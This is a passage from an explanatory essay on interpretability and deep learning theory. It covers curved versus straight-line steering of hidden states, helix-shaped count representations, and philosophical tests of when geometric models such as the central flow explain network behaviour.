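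The exact shape may matter less. Gurnee and colleagues show that ripples appear whenever many points have to stay distinguishable in a few dimensions, so part of the twist comes from packing the points into so few dimensions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares small add-on modules trained on the line-breaking task itself with modules trained to arrange the model's representation of the count as an idealised helix. The average error was 4.6 characters after task training and 7.3 after helix training. On counts from 20 to 300, the helix-trained model's states fitted the ideal helix best, with an $R^2$ of 0.34, while the task-trained model scored 0.19, about the same as the original model's 0.18. So a model can get better at breaking lines without moving closer to the ideal shape.

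Other models may not place line breaks as well. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone doesn't determine how well open models do this.

### Steering along a curve or straight across it

Researchers often try to change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states, which moves them in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares this with moving the states along a curve.

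Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages form a rough circle in the order of the week. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them, then moved the hidden state from one day to another in 50 small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. The problem with the straight route between them is that its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, and no day's hidden state lies near there. The midpoint of the route along the circle falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

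Steering along the curve shifted probability in the model's answers from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Steering across the middle made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports that some of it went to words that aren't days.

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the test with months, letters and ages. They measured how far the output probabilities strayed from a second curve, fitted to the outputs the model gives without interference. They also compared distances between hidden states with distances along that output curve:

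| Task | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The researchers use the term "energy" for their measure of how far a route they chose strays, but it isn't a potential that the model descends.

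This is good evidence that the straight line is the wrong route for these concepts. It is weaker evidence for a smooth curve, because the fitted curve passes through or close to the average state for each day, and a hidden state that resembles the average for Wednesday will naturally produce "Wednesday". Straight segments joining consecutive days would pass through the same states. If that route worked as well, only the order of the days would matter, not the smoothness of the path between them.

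The distances match partly because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model and the answer is the concept itself, so little computation remains to turn the hidden state there into the output. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simple concepts that appear directly in the output.

They also worked backwards from a path along the output curve, searching for hidden states that would produce it and measuring how well those states matched the original curve. For days, months and letters, $R^2$ was between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, $R^2$ was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

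In another test, a language model read a random walk over a 5-by-5 grid whose squares had arbitrary words as names, and its hidden states formed a curved sheet with the same layout. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed the row, mostly without changing the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. A further test used a small network that predicts video of a car on a hill. Following the curve in its hidden states moved the car smoothly up the hill, while the straight route produced blurred images. The distance correlation of 0.99 in that test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between the hidden states themselves.

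*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also finds that steering along a straight line pushes a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along a fitted curve keeps them closer to it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tests less clear-cut concepts, including power-seeking and humour, and reports that curved steering helps most where the representation is most curved.

### Which results need a metric?

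A metric does much less work in these experiments than the word "Riemannian" suggests:

| Result | Geometry it needs |
|---|---|
| Changing the apparent character count | A curve labelled by the count |
| Steering through days, months, letters or ages | A curve with its points in order |
| Steering on the grid | A surface with two coordinates |
| Matching distances between hidden states and outputs | A metric on both curves |
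| Finding hidden states for a chosen path of outputs | A way to measure differences between outputs |
| Stretching and compression in small and recurrent networks | The pullback metric |

Wurgaft and colleagues offer a metric for steering that makes distances shorter where natural hidden states are common and longer elsewhere. The shortest paths should then stay close to the curve. But in their steering experiments, they moved along the fitted curve's own coordinate, which would work the same way without any metric.

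The researchers define a second metric by pulling distances between outputs back to the hidden states, so that a small change in a hidden state is as long as the change it causes in the output. For the days of the week, the outputs can change in only a few independent ways, so all but a few of the hidden state's 4,096 independent directions would have zero length. The researchers add a small multiple of the ordinary flat metric to prevent this.

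A curve also has no intrinsic curvature. Distances measured along a helix are the same as those along a straight wire, so the bends in the counting curve and the circle of days describe how each sits in the surrounding space. The grid's sheet could have intrinsic curvature, but the steering there followed straight lines in the sheet's two coordinates, so that curvature didn't affect the choice of route.

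## When does a geometric description explain a network's behaviour?

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that prediction and explanation are separate projects, so a model can match a system closely without explaining it. They wrote about neural networks as models of the brain, but their advice applies equally when the network is the system and a geometric equation is the model. Before asking whether a model explains a system, we have to say what we want explained and what we would accept as an explanation, although philosophers disagree about what counts as one.

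### Mechanisms and laws

Van Gelder, and later Chemero and Silberstein, held that a law-like account of how a system changes over time can by itself explain the system's behaviour. Kaplan and Craver argued in 2011 that such a dynamical model explains the behaviour only if its variables correspond to parts and activities of the mechanism that produces it.

A model of finger movements shows where they part. If you wag your index fingers alternately and speed up, at some point they switch to moving in mirror symmetry. In 1985 Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this with one variable, the phase difference $\phi$ between the fingers:

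$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

This is a gradient flow on the potential $-a\cos\phi - b\cos 2\phi$. Alternating movement is the rest point at $\phi=\pi$, and a small displacement from it grows at the rate $a-4b$, so alternation is stable when $b/a$ exceeds one quarter. If the ratio falls as the fingers speed up, they switch when it drops below one quarter. The model also predicts that the fingers recover more and more slowly from a nudge shortly before the switch, and experimenters later observed this.

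For a dynamicist, the equation explains the switch, but for Kaplan and Craver it only describes the switch, because $a$ and $b$ don't correspond to any identified part of the muscles or nervous system. A similar objection applies to the equation that Song and colleagues fitted to two summary coordinates of hidden states, since nobody has traced its coefficients to particular attention heads or feed-forward blocks.

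### Explaining by topology

*Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) defends a third kind of explanation, which appeals to patterns of connection or to features of shape that stay the same under stretching. It adopts four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić: the system has some topological property, it shows some behaviour, the behaviour would have been different if the property had been different, and citing the property answers the question of why the behaviour occurs.

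Rabiza's clearest example comes from Christopher Olah. Class A contains the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B contains those from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Suppose every hidden layer of a network has only one unit, and the unit's output always rises with its input. Each layer can then stretch or compress the number line, but A stays between the two halves of B, so no single threshold separates the classes at any depth. We can explain this failure without examining the network's weights. Two units are enough to separate the classes if one switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, because the network can then assign a number to A when only the first is on.

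The explanation still depends on what each unit computes. A single unit that squared its input would separate A from B, because the squares are at most 1/9 for A and at least 4/9 for B. Rabiza's generalisation that data with $n$ dimensions need $n+1$ hidden units is also too broad. They need that many when one class surrounds the other, but one unit is enough when a plane separates the classes.

Rabiza raises and largely accepts the best objection to the wider programme, which is that most of the published cases show a correlation, and correlation doesn't establish that changing the topology would change the behaviour. For example, one group estimated a network's test accuracy from the topology of its activations, with errors between 4.6% and 8.45%. This could be useful without being an explanation. In another case the behaviour does depend on the topology, but trivially, because the researchers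 built a classifier that assigns labels by topological similarity. Rabiza calls many of these results "candidate explanations".

Some studies do intervene. Researchers can delete connections from a network's input graph, then rerun the network to see whether its prediction changes. Rabiza also describes an experiment by Gabrielsson and Carlsson, who found that the first-layer filters of image networks tend to form a loop of edge detectors at different angles. They trained networks on handwritten digits with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop, fixed to random filters, or free to learn. The networks with the ideal loop did substantially better on photographs of house numbers.

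But the ideal filters differ from random ones in what they detect as well as in the shape they form. A further control would treat each filter as a vector of weights and apply the same random rotation to all of them. This would preserve the distances between filters, and therefore the loop, but the filters would no longer detect edges. If the advantage disappeared, the loop alone could not explain it.

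### The case for a mechanics of learning

Training should be easier to explain than finger movements, because engineers wrote down the architecture, the loss and the update rule, and can record every weight. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) start from this advantage in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging. It would predict coarse features of training from first principles, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Jeremy Cohen, one of the paper's fourteen authors, also worked on the central flow.

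They offer five kinds of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions, such as the linear network that learns in stages.
- Networks often become simpler to analyse as their width or depth goes to infinity.
- Simple laws describe some overall measurements. Test loss, for example, falls as a power of the amount of data, computation or parameters.
- Researchers can work out the effects of some hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that engineers choose before training.
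- Networks with different designs, and even networks for images and for text, learn similar representations, although the extent of the similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

The work on hyperparameters has produced the clearest practical result. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, but a set of scaling rules called maximal update parameterization, or μP, keeps it nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse the learning rate on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind μP concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain how well it works at practical widths.

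Whether a forward pass becomes a flow in the infinite-depth limit depends on how each layer's contribution scales with the number of layers $N$. If contributions scale as $1/N$, the hidden states follow a smooth path in the limit, but if they scale as $1/\sqrt N$, the hidden states diffuse along a random path. The difference comes from how random contributions add up. With 100 layers, the first scaling gives independent random vectors of length 0.01, whose sum has length about 0.1 and shrinks as layers are added. The second gives vectors of length 0.1, whose sum has length about 1 and stays about that long as layers are added. Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two scalings, and that it isn't clear which limit matters more.

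Much of this work relies on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that finite networks are best understood as approximations to infinite ones. They say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it, and that it would be false if being finite gave networks some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

They also acknowledge that the theory can't yet predict the exponents in the scaling laws, and that it leaves open the same questions about sharpness as the central flow does. They expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks. It also won't describe what a network's internal features mean, which they leave to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks.

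### Replies on LessWrong

*Quick Paper Review* (2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, recommends the paper as an overview but finds its applications weak. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena that people already knew about, and that even the rules of μP can be found by experiment or derived from toy models. The reviewer adds that engineers who train language models say academic theory of this kind hasn't helped them. Simon, however, said in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, that μP was widely used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both claims rest on testimony, and companies seldom publish enough detail to check them.

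The reviewer also thinks that even a successful learning mechanics would fall short of the theory promised in the title, because it would not identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned. A commenter replied that such sophisticated theory is hard to connect to large language models, which suggests that what is missing is a theory of data. The reviewer was unconvinced, because generalisation also depends on how a network learns, and there may be no adequate explanation of the kind the commenter wants.

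An older experiment supports part of the commenter's point. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks which classify photographs well can also memorise randomly assigned labels, as *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) recounts. One network reached 95.2% accuracy on training images with random labels. An account of generalisation that mentions only the architecture and the optimizer would apply equally to networks trained on true labels and on random ones, so it can't explain why only the former do well on new images.

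This limits what the central flow can explain, since its equations apply to any loss, whether the labels are true or random. But it was designed to explain the path of training, and failing to explain generalisation doesn't count against it for that purpose. In the comments on the same post, one reader compared current theory to physics before the Second World War, when partial theories came well before a complete one. The post's writer replied that a new approach should offer either a clear new insight or impressive experimental results.

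### When a false assumption still explains

All the models discussed so far assume something false. Colaço and colleagues argue that this is no objection in itself, because a model should be judged by whether it is accurate about the features it attributes to the system. The ideal gas law, for instance, can be derived by assuming infinitely many particles. No real gas has that many, but the resulting error in the predicted pressure is negligible.

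The linearized network, a popular idealisation, shows how a geometric description can fail to explain a network's behaviour. It replaces the real network with its best linear approximation in the parameters, calculated at the start of training. The approximation becomes exact under one way of taking the width to infinity. Yet *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026) calls the result "definitely not how neural networks learn", because the network's internal features don't change during training.

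The two-weight network that learns in stages illustrates the problem. In this network, a pattern's strength $u=ab$ grows at the rate $(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$, where $s$ is the final strength. Linearizing the network keeps $a^2+b^2$ at its starting value.

If $a=10$ and $b=0$ at the start, $a^2+b^2$ rises only from 100 to 100.3 while the network learns a pattern of strength 4, so freezing it introduces almost no error. If instead $a=b$ and $ab=0.001$ at the start, the frozen rate is 0.002, and the linearized network needs about 346 units of time to learn half of any pattern. The real network needs 1.04 units for a pattern of strength 4 and 3.45 for one of strength 1. The approximation removes the growth of the weights, and that growth causes the stages.

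A single rate can't fit both patterns. A rate of 0.67 gives the correct halfway time for the strong pattern, 1.04, but it gives the weak pattern the same time. Choosing a separate rate for each pattern would match both halfway times but wouldn't explain them, because we would have chosen the rates to produce those times. A false assumption is therefore acceptable if relaxing it hardly changes the result and if it doesn't remove the cause of what we want to explain.

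An approximation can be provably exact in some limit and still be poor in practice. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes this point about singular learning theory, which studies learning through the geometry of the loss. The theory's predictions become exact with unlimited data, but with finite data the errors can be very large in networks with many parameters.

### Four tests

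Much of the philosophical dispute can be turned into questions that an experiment could answer:

1. Does the model predict something that nobody used to build or fit it?
2. Does it say what will happen if we intervene?
3. Can we measure its terms independently of the result they are supposed to explain?
4. Does it do better than a simpler description?

The second test is a practical version of Kostić's third condition. The third test is weaker than Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because we can sometimes measure a quantity without knowing which part of the mechanism it belongs to. The metric from the Lyapunov theorem fails the third test because its formula contains the velocity it is meant to explain.

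### The central flow

The central flow passes the first test because it predicts the size of the swings. But the complaint about explaining known phenomena is partly justified for sharpness, because researchers already knew from experiments that sharpness stays at the threshold and built this into the derivation.

It also makes definite predictions about interventions. Suppose a run at a learning rate of 0.01 has reached the edge of stability, where the sharpness is about 200. Halving the learning rate raises this threshold to 400. The flow predicts that the swings will die out and training will then follow ordinary gradient flow, so the sharpness can rise until it reaches 400. If the swings continued at the same size, the model would be wrong.

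The terms easily pass the third test, because researchers can calculate the gradient, the sharpness and the direction in which sharpness rises at a single point, use them to predict the variance of the swings, and then measure that variance in a separate run.

The central flow also passes the fourth test, because plain gradient flow is simpler but stops matching the training path at the edge of stability. Solving the central flow takes far more computation than training does, so its value is in explaining why the path bends where it does.

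Kaplan and Craver could accept most of this as mechanistic, because the swings and the force that reduces sharpness are both activities of the training process. The parameters, however, are mostly to either side of the averaged path, not on it. A dynamicist could accept the account too, because the flow is a law of motion. The dispute therefore makes little difference here, at least for the small networks and full-batch training on which researchers have tested the flow.

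### Reasoning as a smooth flow

Zhou and colleagues' claim that reasoning follows a smooth flow does less well, but their experiment found a real pattern. Texts with the same logical template had similar hidden-state displacements, even though nobody fitted the hidden states to produce this similarity. A good theory of how models read arguments should explain it.

The smooth curve predicts nothing new, because researchers draw it through hidden states they have already recorded. A predictive version would use the first five points of a path to forecast the sixth. The forecast would support the model only if it were more accurate than both assuming that the state stays where it is and assuming that it repeats its last displacement.

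A bigger gap is that the flow model doesn't predict where a hidden state will go if we nudge it off the curve, because velocities are defined only along the curve. Shuffling the steps of an argument was an intervention on the text, but many explanations that don't involve a flow would also predict its result.

The results on the third test are mixed. Zhou and colleagues fixed the logical template of each text before any model processed it, so their measure of logic doesn't depend on the hidden states. They can also measure the displacements, but not the continuous velocity between two steps.

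The claim hasn't passed the fourth test, because sentence length and the step numbers cited in the text might explain the similarity. A simple check would be to replace each hidden state with a list of only the step's length and the step numbers it cites, then repeat the comparison. If templates were just as easy to tell apart from these lists, the experiment would not be evidence that the model follows the logic.

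The philosophical dispute makes little difference here too, but for the opposite reason. The description provides neither a law of motion that a dynamicist could accept as an explanation nor the parts that a mechanist would require.

### Is it only redescription?

The central flow explains why sharpness stops rising at the threshold by isolating the one effect responsible, among the many in a real network: the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. A critic could say that even this redescribes something we already know, since the update rule of gradient descent determines every step. But we could know that rule, and have a complete record of the weights, without knowing why sharpness stops rising.

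Defenders of the reasoning work can point out that description often comes before explanation. Simon and colleagues note that the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm began as regularities in measurements, which physicists explained later. The reasoning work also found a pattern in displacements that was not visible in positions. A critic can accept this and reply that Kepler's laws could be used to predict where a planet would be next month. Simon and colleagues also warn that most overall measurements of a network don't obey any simple law. And researchers found the pattern in the displacements by subtracting one hidden state from the next, which requires neither a smooth curve nor a flow.
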